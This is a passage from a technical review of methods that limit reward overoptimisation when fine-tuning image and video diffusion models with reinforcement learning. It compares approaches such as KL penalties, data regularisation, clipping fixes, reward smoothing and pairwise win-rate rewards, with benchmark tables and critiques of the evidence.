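GARDO nearly matched the training reward of the runs without a penalty and avoided most of the damage seen in those runs. But the uniform penalty had the best HPSv3 score on both tasks, and GARDO's HPSv3 score on the GenEval task ended below the untuned generator's. When He and colleagues continued GARDO's text run to 1,400 updates, the text score rose to 0.96 and the HPSv3 score fell to 9.51.

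GARDO's main advantage over a uniform penalty is probably speed. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval with a uniform penalty after more updates. The uniform penalty slowed learning on a counting task. After 2,000 updates on prompts for one to nine objects, a uniform penalty with β = 0.04 gave 41% accuracy, while GARDO and training without a penalty both gave 77%. GARDO also did best on prompts for ten objects, which were absent from training, with 38% accuracy against 28% without a penalty and 9% with the uniform one.

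GARDO also worked with DiffusionNFT. After 400 updates it reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for a uniform penalty. However, diversity still fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57, which was slightly better than the 13.87 with a uniform penalty.

Most of these tests used a text reader and an object check as training rewards, and used learned reward models, the subject of the rest of this report, for held-out evaluation. The exception is a run on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, in which GARDO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with a uniform penalty and did better on the held-out scores. He and colleagues also evaluated with the LAION predictor and ImageReward, which control the gate, and measured diversity with the encoder used in training. HPSv3 gives a more independent evaluation, but they report no human ratings.

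The gate also can't detect an error that all three reward models share. In Hong and colleagues' test on broken objects, the LAION predictor scored the flawed image higher more than half the time, so an image with a duplicated limb might pass the gate as trustworthy. The extra reward models add little compute for images, but He and colleagues leave open whether the method would take too much compute for video.

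### Tying the generator to data

The usual penalty compares the two generators on images that the trained one makes. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that this makes the penalty unreliable when it is most needed. As the trained generator drifts, its half-finished images become unlike anything in the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions for them may then be poor, and a small difference from a poor prediction doesn't show that the image is good. The team tested this on Cosmos2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA, with a strong penalty of β = 0.1. The divergence levelled off midway through training, yet the videos later developed unrealistic noise textures.

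DDRL measures the departure on data instead. Each update combines a GRPO step on eight videos generated for one prompt with the original denoising loss on a video from a data set. If the generator gets worse at denoising ordinary videos, this loss rises. DDRL doesn't need to keep a copy of the reference model in memory.

The denoising loss corresponds to a KL divergence with the two models swapped. As in the earlier beach example, this version is infinite if the trained generator drops a whole type of image, so it discourages the generator from doing so. Swapping the models without another change would move the optimum, so Ye and colleagues transform the reward to correct for this. They prove that the best generator is again p*, with the data distribution in place of p_ref. The algorithm they ran leaves out the transformation, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results. Because the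 target has the same form, GX-Chen and colleagues' argument still applies to it: a β that is too small compared with the differences in reward favours a narrow set of outputs in either direction of the divergence.

Xu and colleagues had already mixed the ordinary denoising loss into ReFL in 2023. DDRL adds the link to the penalised objective and a far larger test, with about a million GPU-hours and 9,600 blind votes. Ye and colleagues trained generators with 2 and 14 billion parameters on two automatic video rewards, VideoAlign and VBench. Fifteen people compared DDRL's videos with those from competing methods. The table gives results for VideoAlign and videos made from text alone. DDRL's lead is the share of votes it won minus the share it lost.

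| Generator | Reward, 2 billion | DDRL's lead | Reward, 14 billion | DDRL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.408 | 22.9 points | 0.359 | 8.4 points |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 points | 0.494 | 4.9 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 points | 0.476 | 6.7 points |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.555 | – |

DDRL won all 24 comparisons in the study, by between 3 and 23 points. Each comparison had about 400 votes, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Many of the leads could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain 24 wins out of 24. About half of the voters were among the paper's authors. They voted blind, but they may have recognised their own method's outputs.

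With the smaller generator, DanceGRPO got a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes, which Ye and colleagues treat as a sign of reward hacking. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. DanceGRPO raised the first two, but its text alignment fell from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL raised all three. However, DDRL's lead over the untuned generator was larger than its lead over DanceGRPO in seven of eight settings. This suggests indirectly that voters would usually have preferred DanceGRPO to no training, so these runs may show a less efficient method more than a harmful one.

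Ye and colleagues had shortened the runs to limit the damage to the baselines. When they trained the smaller generator for twice as long, voters preferred the original to both the DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO versions. Voters still preferred the DDRL version to the original, by 32% to 16%, and the rest were ties.

An experiment on images suggests that DDRL's advantage does not come only from good videos that its rivals never get. Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, and their only data were images that the untuned generator had made. The three methods ended with similar text scores, 0.82 for DDRL and 0.85 for both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. In the human vote, DDRL led Flow-GRPO by 22 points and DanceGRPO by 53, because the other two had simplified their pictures around large, central captions. NVIDIA used DDRL for the released version of Cosmos-Predict2.5.

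Ye and colleagues also noticed that when a generator's denoising loss on ordinary data had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked. They offer this only as an indication, but checking it requires no second reward model or human votes.

### Matching differences in reward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use the formula for p* as a training target. At the optimum,

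r(x) = β·log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z

so the reward of each image specifies how much more probable the image should become. The obstacle is Z, which depends on every image that the generator could make for the prompt. But Z is the same for all images of one prompt, so it disappears when the method subtracts the group's average from both sides. For images A and B at β = 0.1, the logarithms of the two probability ratios should differ by 2, whatever Z is.

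Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) trains the generator to match these differences with a squared error. It estimates each log-ratio by adding noise to the finished image and comparing how well the current generator and the reference model predict the velocity. If the current generator predicts it better, the image has probably become more likely under that generator. With a fixed reference model, this target is finite, so the loss stops raising A's likelihood relative to B's once the gap is large enough, whereas a policy gradient without a penalty keeps raising it.

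In practice, the reference model can't stay fixed, because the estimates become noisy as the generator moves away from it. CRD therefore uses a reference model that slowly follows the current generator, and a separate, faster-moving copy to generate the images. Since a moving reference allows unlimited drift, Zhu and colleagues add a second penalty for departing from the original generator.

This second penalty compares the trained generator with the original generator using classifier-free guidance. CRD trains without guidance, and the original is much weaker without it, so a penalty tied to the unguided original would pull the images towards poor quality. Zhu and colleagues also multiply the penalty by the image's raw score, which is between 0 and 1. An image with a score of 0 is not penalised, while an image with a score near 1 receives nearly the full penalty, since pushing it further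 is likely to exploit the reward. GARDO has a similar aim but uses disagreement between reward models to decide which images to penalise.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval's check and on text rendering, then scored other prompts with held-out reward models:

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | Text score | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
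| None | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.279 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | – | 0.93 | 0.58 | – |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.274 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.282 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.253 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 0.196 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.284 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.281 |

CRD did far less damage than DiffusionNFT, which reached the highest text score but a strongly negative ImageReward. CRD's held-out scores are about the same as those of Flow-GRPO with its ordinary penalty. Zhu and colleagues claim that CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is faster training, and their runs took less than 36 hours on at most four H100 GPUs. Like most of the GARDO tests, these runs used rule-based rewards and automatic judges, so they provide little evidence of how well CRD would resist the faults of a learned preference model.

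An experiment by Zhu and colleagues is directly relevant to GARDO's moving reference. When they let CRD's reference model follow the generator more quickly, the reward rose faster, but the divergence from the original generator became large and unstable. The images ended up as plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well with the text reader but left out the rest of the scene.

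## Early stopping, weight scaling and clipped updates

A KL penalty changes the training objective, but developers can instead leave the reward and objective as they are and limit how much the generator changes. The simplest way is early stopping, which uses a checkpoint from before the images got worse. Black and colleagues did this with DDPO, and Prabhudesai and colleagues did it with AlignProp. However, someone has to keep checking the images to decide when to stop.

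### Scaling down the trained weights

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared early stopping with two other remedies. One was a KL penalty, computed as a squared difference between the noise predictions of the original and trained generators. The other was to multiply the LoRA weights by a number α below 1 after training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and judged the results with PickScore.

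Scaling the weights worked best in this comparison, but no people judged the images, and PickScore shares its backbone with HPSv2. The KL penalty may also have been at a disadvantage, because it covered only the last denoising step.

Scaling gives every strength between the original and the fully tuned generator from a single training run, so users can try several values of α without retraining. Early stopping also takes one run, but it offers only the checkpoints that the developers saved. A KL penalty requires a new run for every strength. Clark and colleagues used α = 0.75 for the sample images from a generator they trained on a mix of three rewards.

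In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) show how much GPU time this can save. They tried eight strengths of KL penalty at 32 H100 hours each, or 256 hours for one generator and one reward. Stable Diffusion XL produced its best images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at the values that suited XL.

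They also show that scaling can act like a penalty. Suppose training has reached the minimum of a quadratic loss. Adding a penalty of strength a for distance from the original weights, measured by the loss's own curvature, moves the minimum to where the LoRA weights are 1/(1 + a) times their old values. Scaling by α = 0.75 therefore corresponds to a penalty of strength 1/3. The equivalence is only approximate because real losses are not exactly quadratic and most reward fine-tuning stops before it reaches a minimum.

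Jena and colleagues' experiments only partly support Clark and colleagues' ranking. Scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for generators trained on PickScore, but the KL penalty seemed to do better for those trained on HPSv2, the reward Clark and colleagues used. The results may conflict because Jena and colleagues measured how much variety a generator kept at a given training reward, whereas Clark and colleagues measured scores from a held-out reward model.

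### Why dropout and a variety bonus failed

Clark and colleagues tried two ways to preserve variety, and both failed. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the aesthetic predictor, and the other was a bonus for dissimilar images.

Jena and colleagues explain why dropout could not have worked. Over many updates, the generator maximises its average score across all the randomly thinned predictors that dropout produces, and that average is a fixed reward. Suppose there are only two thinned predictors. Image A scores 6 with one and 8 with the other, while image B scores 7.5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 6.75, so the generator still does best by making only A. Averaging might remove some of the predictor's errors, but it doesn't reward the generator for varying its pictures.

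The bonus for dissimilarity may have failed partly because it compared so few images. Clark and colleagues' small runs used batches of four, and pairing each image with one other gives two comparisons instead of the possible six. With 45 animal prompts, most pairs would have shown different animals, so the bonus mainly rewarded differences between animals, such as a horse and a dog, which doesn't require the generator to vary how it draws horses. Clark and colleagues tried two measures of dissimilarity, LPIPS and plain Euclidean distance, and were satisfied with neither.

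### Mixing the original and the tuned generator

LoRA scaling weakens the fine-tuning equally at every sampling step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because the early steps determine what kind of picture emerges and the later ones mostly refine it. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional example, with data clustered around −1 and 1. A very noisy point can still end up in either cluster, but a point with little noise stays in the one it is near.

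Their method, annealed importance guidance, uses mostly the original generator early in sampling and mostly the tuned one later. At each step, the sampler combines their two predictions:

prediction = γ·original + (1 − γ)·tuned, with γ = 1 − ((T − t)/T)ᵖ

With p = 2, the original generator's share is 100% at the start, 75% halfway through, 44% after three quarters of the steps, and zero at the end. A larger p keeps this share high for longer. Like LoRA scaling, this method needs no extra training, and users can adjust it freely. But the sampler has to run both generators at almost every step, which roughly doubles the computation for each image.

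To compare the remedies, Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL on PickScore and on HPSv2, using gradients from the last denoising step. They varied the strength of each remedy and plotted the training reward against several measures of variety, based on 50 images for each of 40 prompts.

One of these measures, the spectral distance, can distinguish lost variety from a shifted mean in cases where FID cannot. In the earlier one-feature example, FID was 0.25 both for a generator whose mean had shifted by 0.5 and for one whose standard deviation had halved. The spectral distance compares only the variances, so it is 0 for the first generator and (1 − 0.25)², or about 0.56, for the second.

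For generators trained on PickScore, annealed importance guidance kept more variety at a given reward than either LoRA scaling or the KL penalty. LoRA scaling came close on FID but did worse on spectral distance and on recall, which measures how much of the original generator's range the tuned one still covers. The advantage of annealed importance guidance was smaller for generators trained on HPSv2. Its images also matched their prompts better than those from LoRA scaling, according to CLIP, except on prompts for photographs.

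A study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes also tested the method. Each participant saw nine images from the mixed generator beside nine from the fully tuned one. Participants clearly preferred the mixed generator for variety and quality, and saw no loss in how well the images matched the prompt. Showing nine images at a time lets people notice a collapse they would miss in single images. But the study did not include LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so the claim that mixing beats those remedies depends on automatic measures.

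The method also assumes that every kind of picture the original generator makes has a high-scoring version nearby. Jena and colleagues say this is usually true for style but may not be true for the number or position of objects. For example, if the original generator has already laid out three cats, a tuned generator that takes over late can hardly add a fourth.

### Resetting neurons in the critic

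Other methods limit the change during training. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a critic to DDPO. The critic is a small network that predicts the final score from a half-finished image, and each denoising step gets credit for the difference between the actual score and this prediction. The method updates the generator after every denoising step, or 100 times per round of images instead of DDPO's usual two. Plain DDPO also learned faster with 100 updates, but it over-optimised more.

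The TDPO-R method resets part of the critic every ten rounds to counter its suspected overfitting to images seen early in training. It gives new random weights to the active neurons (those that respond to at least some images) and leaves the dormant ones (those that always output zero) unchanged.

This choice came from an unexpected result. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons reduce a network's ability to learn, and that resetting them helps. Here, resetting the dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse, while resetting the active ones reduced it. Resetting the whole critic also made overoptimisation worse, so the benefit doesn't come simply from resetting neurons. The researchers think dormant neurons restrain the critic from fitting an imperfect reward too closely, but they don't test this directly.

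The evidence for TDPO-R comes from held-out reward models and example images, not human ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and plotted the score from a held-out reward model against it. TDPO-R kept higher held-out scores than DDPO and AlignProp in all three pairings. Two pairings used PickScore and HPSv2, which share a backbone, so the third, the LAION aesthetic score with ImageReward, is more informative. In that pairing, TDPO-R also did better than a KL penalty.

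Among pictures with the same aesthetic score, around 7, DDPO's animals had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for the prompts "shark" and "fish". TDPO-R's backgrounds were more varied and better suited to the animal.

### Clipping that misses the high-scoring images

DDPO and GRPO already limit each update by clipping the importance ratio, ρ. *GRPO-Guard* shows that this limit barely works for high-scoring images in flow models. Suppose that training has shifted the average next image by Δ. If s is the standard deviation of the sampler's noise and ε the noise it drew, then

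log ρ = −‖Δ‖² / 2s² − Δ·ε / s

The term with ε is positive as often as negative, but the squared term is always negative, so most ratios fall below 1. For example, suppose an image has 10,000 values, each shifts by 0.04s, and the log-ratio is averaged over them. The average log-ratio is then about −0.0008, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Flow-GRPO clips the ratio at 0.9999 and 1.0001, so in this example about 96% of ratios fall below the lower limit and about 1% rise above the upper limit.

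For an image with a positive advantage, only the upper limit can stop an update. In the Flow-GRPO run that the researchers measured, no update reached it, so training could keep making the steps behind a high-scoring image more probable, whether the score reflected quality or an error in the reward model.

GRPO-Guard adds ‖Δ‖²/2s² to the log-ratio and multiplies the result by s, which leaves −Δ·ε. This is centred on zero, so both clipping limits can take effect, and its spread is similar at every step. It also evens out the gradients, which differed between denoising steps by a factor of about 20 before the change and about 2.5 after it.

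The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out reward models.

| Training reward | Method | Reward reached | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned | – | 0.293 | 1.06 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 |
| GenEval | With GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.254 | 0.87 |
| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 |
| Text rendering | With GRPO-Guard | 0.93 | 0.286 | 1.06 |
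| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 |
| PickScore | With GRPO-Guard | 23.3 | 0.337 | 1.47 |

GRPO-Guard reduced the damage at nearly the same training reward, but didn't always prevent it. Both held-out scores were still well below the untuned generator's after training on GenEval. The results were better for FLUX.1-dev, trained on GenEval with DanceGRPO. Its ImageReward score fell from 1.01 to 0.79 without GRPO-Guard and rose to 1.08 with it.

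The held-out scores can miss serious flaws. In the PickScore runs, Flow-GRPO raised both scores, yet its generator drew almost the same face from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies. With GRPO-Guard, the faces stayed varied and the bodies looked realistic.

People compared 100 pairs of images each for GenEval and text rendering. They preferred GRPO-Guard to the uncorrected methods for image quality and overall. The study didn't cover the PickScore runs, so there is no human comparison for training on a learned preference model.

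*GRPO-Guard* also compares the correction with a KL penalty of strength 0.04 on text rendering. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. The correction allowed faster learning and gave a higher held-out score, and it still helped when combined with the penalty. But better clipping can't repair a faulty reward, and the researchers say that fully solving the problem would require a better reward model.

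### Limiting the length of the velocity

In *NormGuard* (June 2026), Pan, Pang and colleagues look for a specific change that accompanies the damage. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with DiffusionNFT and two other methods, the generator's predicted velocity vectors became 5% to 15% longer, and its images had excessive contrast, oversharpened edges and unnatural white balance.

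A short calculation connects the two. A flow model starts from noise ε and subtracts a total displacement D to reach the image x₀. If every velocity becomes longer by a fraction δ and keeps its direction, the result is

ε − (1 + δ)D = (1 + δ)x₀ − δε

Lengthening the velocities by a small fraction δ raises the average squared size of the latent image by about 2δ, so velocities that are 10% longer add about 20%. After decoding, this increase appears as stronger variation in brightness and colour. In the trained generators, the variance of brightness rose by 24% to 46%.

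Shortening the velocities during sampling doesn't solve the problem. Pan and colleagues rescaled them to the original generator's lengths, and the PickScore reward hardly changed, but the images still looked oversharpened and badly lit. They suggest that the trained weights have adapted to the longer velocities. NormGuard therefore adds a penalty during training:

λ·max( 0, ‖v_θ‖² / ‖v_ref‖² − 1 )

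The penalty is 0.21λ for a velocity 10% longer than the original model's, and zero for one of equal or shorter length. It adds a term to the training loss, but is much narrower than a KL penalty, which also discourages changes of direction.

The penalty should reduce the reward only slightly if longer velocities don't systematically raise the score. Pan and colleagues checked this on 6,400 samples and found that lengthening the velocities slightly would have raised the score for some images and lowered it for others, with an average effect close to zero.

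The NormGuard experiments covered two generators and three training methods, with PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards. The penalty improved image quality consistently and realism in most settings, while keeping most of the gain in reward. The benefit was largest when the sampler used few steps, and early stopping did not account for it. The AI models Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1 rated quality, and programs that detect generated images measured realism. These evaluators are at least different from the reward models used in training.

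### Training only some of the denoising steps

In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) limit the change with AdaScope, which leaves out parts of the denoising process and works with existing policy gradient methods. They argue that the connection between early steps and the final score is too uncertain, while late steps can adjust only small details, which encourages reward hacking.

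AdaScope chooses the range of denoising steps to train using one-step guesses at the finished image. It starts training at the step where the CLIP similarity between the guesses and the prompt begins to change steadily, which suggests that the main structure is in place. It stops at the step where the reward model's score for the guesses levels off.

Yan and colleagues combined AdaScope with four existing methods and report better results on six metrics, with an overall improvement of 66%. They report both that computation fell by 59% and that it fell to 59% of its original level, which would be a saving of only 41%.

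Other results support leaving out the late steps. In the SRPO study, annotators most often picked the generator trained only on late steps as the worst. The case for leaving out the early steps is weaker, since LeapAlign did worse on GenEval when its training skipped them. Differences in the reward may explain much of this disagreement. A generator can learn a new style without changing its layouts, but it probably has to change what happens in the early steps to draw the right number of objects in the right places.

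## Correcting, smoothing and combining frozen reward models

The remedies described so far restrict the generator and leave the score unchanged. Developers can also correct the score without retraining the reward model. They can check how the score changes when the image or prompt is altered slightly, compare images in pairs, or add a second reward model with different faults.

### Taking the worst nearby score

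If tiny changes to an image can raise its score a lot, a high score is more trustworthy when it survives such changes. Kim and Sim use this idea in RSA-FT, a method for reward backpropagation. It replaces the score of an image x with the lowest score within a small distance ρ:

r̃(x, c) = min r(x + δ, c), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

Searching every possible change would take too long, so RSA-FT takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

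r̃(x, c) ≈ r( x − ρ·∇r / ‖∇r‖, c )

Over such a short step, the score falls by about ρ times the length of the gradient. Suppose image A scores 0.30 with a gradient of length 4, and image B scores 0.29 with a gradient of length 1. With ρ = 0.01, A's smoothed score is 0.26 and B's is 0.28, so training now favours B.

Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights. One update goes like this:

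1. Generate an image and score it.
2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image, and from it a shift of length 0.01 that lowers the score.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the generator's weights, and shift the weights by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Generate the image again with the shifted weights, add the image shift from step 2, and score the result.
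5. Use the gradient of this lower score to update the original weights.

The reward model itself doesn't change, but each update needs extra computation.

To test whether steep scores go with worse images, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K. During training they tracked the reward's sharpness, which is the average drop from an image's score to the worst score nearby. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. However, the measurements come from successive points in training, so longer training could have made the scores steeper and also damaged the images for some other reason.

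The next table shows how RSA-FT affects three existing methods on prompts from HPSv2's data set. The HPSv2.1 scores are multiplied by 100.

| Training on HPSv2 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 |

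AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2.1 score slightly and lowered PickScore. Adding RSA-FT raised both scores substantially. But AlignProp alone had barely learned in this set-up, and even with RSA-FT it scored below plain ReFL. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fixing a failing training run rather than from preventing reward hacking. For ReFL, which already worked, adding RSA-FT raised PickScore by 0.17. That gain corresponds to people choosing the new image about 54% of the time.

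Gains were also small on larger generators. On FLUX.1-dev, RSA-FT raised ReFL's PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64. A human study supported the method, but Kim and Sim say that the study, with 17 participants, is too small for definitive conclusions.

RSA-FT doesn't reliably keep the generator close to its starting point either. Kim and Sim measured the FID between images from the original and tuned generators. Adding RSA-FT reduced it from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

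Smoothing can remove narrow peaks in the score, but not a broad bias. In the earlier example of colour saturation, the reward model gave 1.5 points per unit of saturation, even where more saturation made the images worse. With ρ = 0.01, the worst nearby score is 0.015 lower everywhere, so the generator still gains 1.5 points per unit of saturation.

### Checking the score against other prompts

A high score for "two dogs" means little if the same image scores just as high for "three dogs". *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* turns this observation into a correction called TextNorm. The reward model scores the image with the real prompt c and with several contrasting prompts cⱼ, and the new reward is

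exp( r(x, c)/τ ) / [ exp( r(x, c)/τ ) + Σⱼ exp( r(x, cⱼ)/τ ) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly score differences affect the corrected reward. Suppose an image scores 22.0 for "two dogs", 21.5 for "three dogs" and 20.0 for "two cats". With τ = 0.5, the corrected reward is 1 / (1 + 0.37 + 0.02), or 0.72. If glossy lighting adds one point to all three scores, the result is still 0.72. SRPO cancels this kind of bias in a similar way, by subtracting one score from another.

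The contrasting prompts have to describe mistakes the generator might plausibly make. For simple prompts, a rule can change the number or the object. For complicated ones, the researchers had ChatGPT write alternatives, with examples of common failures.

Three annotators labelled each of 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as matching its prompt or not. Without the correction, PickScore gave a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. Correcting the scores with contrasting prompts from a language model raised this to 78.0%, but using random prompts instead lowered it to 64.1%.

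A larger improvement, to 82.2%, came from correcting ImageReward in the same way and combining it with PickScore. For some types of prompt, the researchers averaged the two corrected rewards. For others, they also subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined reward = mean − λ·variance

If the two corrected rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.04, so λ = 1 gives 0.66.

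Human judges then compared generators trained on the different rewards, with three annotators for each of 60 sets of four images. In one experiment, the researchers generated 100 images per prompt, kept the ten with the highest reward, and retrained the generator on them. The TextNorm version won about twice as often as it lost on how well the images matched their prompts, with similar image quality. In another experiment, which used DDPO, TextNorm's advantage in prompt match was larger, but image quality was worse.

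The researchers suspect that quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned prompt match. The formula may also contribute, because it cancels out any feature that raises the score for every prompt, whether that feature is a bias or a real improvement, such as a sharper image.

The result also depends on more than the training signal. The researchers used the reward model that trained each generator to select its checkpoint, taking the earliest one at which the largest number of images outscored those from the original generator. A more accurate reward model could therefore lead to better results because training stopped at a better time. The fine-tuning prompts also came from the benchmark on which the researchers had tuned TextNorm's settings.

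### Learning the correction

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, start from a similar observation about HPSv2.1, which gave a high score to an oily, heavily rendered picture even though the prompt asked for minimalism. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. Choosing such words by hand is slow, and there may be no single word that describes the bias exactly, so they learn a correction instead.

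HPSv2.1 turns the prompt into a vector e and scores an image by how closely its own vector aligns with e. The new method, D²-Align, learns another vector b of the same length as e and uses it to adjust the prompt:

e₊ = (e + b) / ‖e + b‖

e₋ = (e − b) / ‖e − b‖

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

The reward is the alignment between the image and ẽ. Without the rescaling in the first two lines, ẽ would be e + 2b. The correction therefore works roughly like a second reward for images whose vectors point along b, regardless of the prompt.

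Training has two stages. First, D²-Align keeps the generator frozen and adjusts b for 3,000 steps to raise the scores of the generator's images. Then it freezes b and trains the generator for 20 steps with the corrected reward. The reward model stays frozen throughout. In both stages, D²-Align adds known noise to a finished image and recovers the image much as Direct-Align does.

The first stage uses no human labels, so the method has no direct information about which features HPSv2.1 overrates. Its success may come from b picking up features common in the original generator's images. Rewarding those features would then make the generator less likely to lose them, somewhat like a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

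### Measuring variety across prompts

Chen and colleagues also introduce DivGenBench, which tests whether a generator still produces different kinds of image when prompts ask for them. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** Prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average similarity between pairs. Lower is better.
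- **Art styles.** Prompts name one of 27 styles. The measure estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover, relative to what other real paintings cover.
- **Layouts.** Prompts ask for two to five objects. An object detector finds them, and the measure is one minus the average overlap between their positions in different images for the same prompt.
- **Tone.** Prompts ask for different brightness, contrast or saturation. The measure adds up the standard deviations of these three properties across the images.

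The face measure can detect repeated faces that comparisons within a single prompt may miss. But the measures mostly reward images for differing from each other rather than for matching the prompt. A generator that varied brightness at random would score well on the tone measure, even if it made dark pictures when the prompt asked for bright ones.

All the trained generators in this table started from FLUX.1-dev and used HPSv2.1 as the reward.

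| Training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

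The generator tuned with Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its style coverage and more than half of its tonal variety. The one tuned with D²-Align did slightly better than the untuned generator on all four measures of variety, although its GenEval score still fell.

Twenty people also chose the best of five images, one from each generator, for 100 ordinary prompts. They chose D²-Align's image 48% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In a second study, they picked the generator that best showed the requested variety. For art styles, D²-Align got 37% of the votes, the untuned generator 18% and Flow-GRPO 9%.

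The comparison isn't entirely even, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained for 300 steps without the reward model's gradient, while SRPO and D²-Align trained for 20 steps with it. SRPO also kept most of its variety, so the short training may have helped. However, Chen and colleagues report that adding their learned vector to DanceGRPO reduced the collapse there too. They also found that it worked better than hand-picked words such as "realistic".

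D²-Align's correction depends on the reward model's structure. It should also work with PickScore, which has the same structure as HPSv2.1, but D²-Align would need a different way to insert it into HPSv3 and other vision-language models.

### Comparing images with each other

*Pref-GRPO* replaces scores with comparisons. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G images, and a judge network chooses the better image in every pair. The reward for image i is its win rate:

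wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (G − 1)

The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the division by the group's standard deviation.

The paper argues that this removes what it calls illusory advantage, where the division turns tiny differences in score into strong updates. Win rates run from 0 to 1, so they vary more within a group than scores do, but the division cancels this extra spread too. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, as in the earlier example with four evenly spaced scores. These advantages are the same whether the best image is much better than the others or barely better.

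Win rates limit the benefit of an unusually high score. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one image in a group of eight a score far above the other seven, which have nearly equal scores. That image's advantage is about 2.6 under ordinary GRPO, but about 1.5 with win rates from a consistent ranking, however large its lead. This limit may explain the method's stability better than the wider spread of the rewards does.

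The experiments separate the effect of win rates from that of the judge. All the trained generators started from FLUX.1-dev. One was trained directly on UnifiedReward's scores, another on win rates calculated from those scores, and Pref-GRPO's on pairwise image comparisons by the version of UnifiedReward that reasons step by step. The main test is UniGenBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images generated from 600 prompts meet specific requirements.

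| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

Converting the scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and changing to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. The conversion had a clearer effect on the images. Training on UnifiedReward's scores made them unnaturally dark, and converting those scores to win rates greatly reduced the darkening.

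The improvement on UniGenBench may be somewhat inflated, because the same automatic procedure generated both the training and test prompts. Gemini's checks matched the majority vote of five human annotators 83% of the time. No people compared the finished generators.

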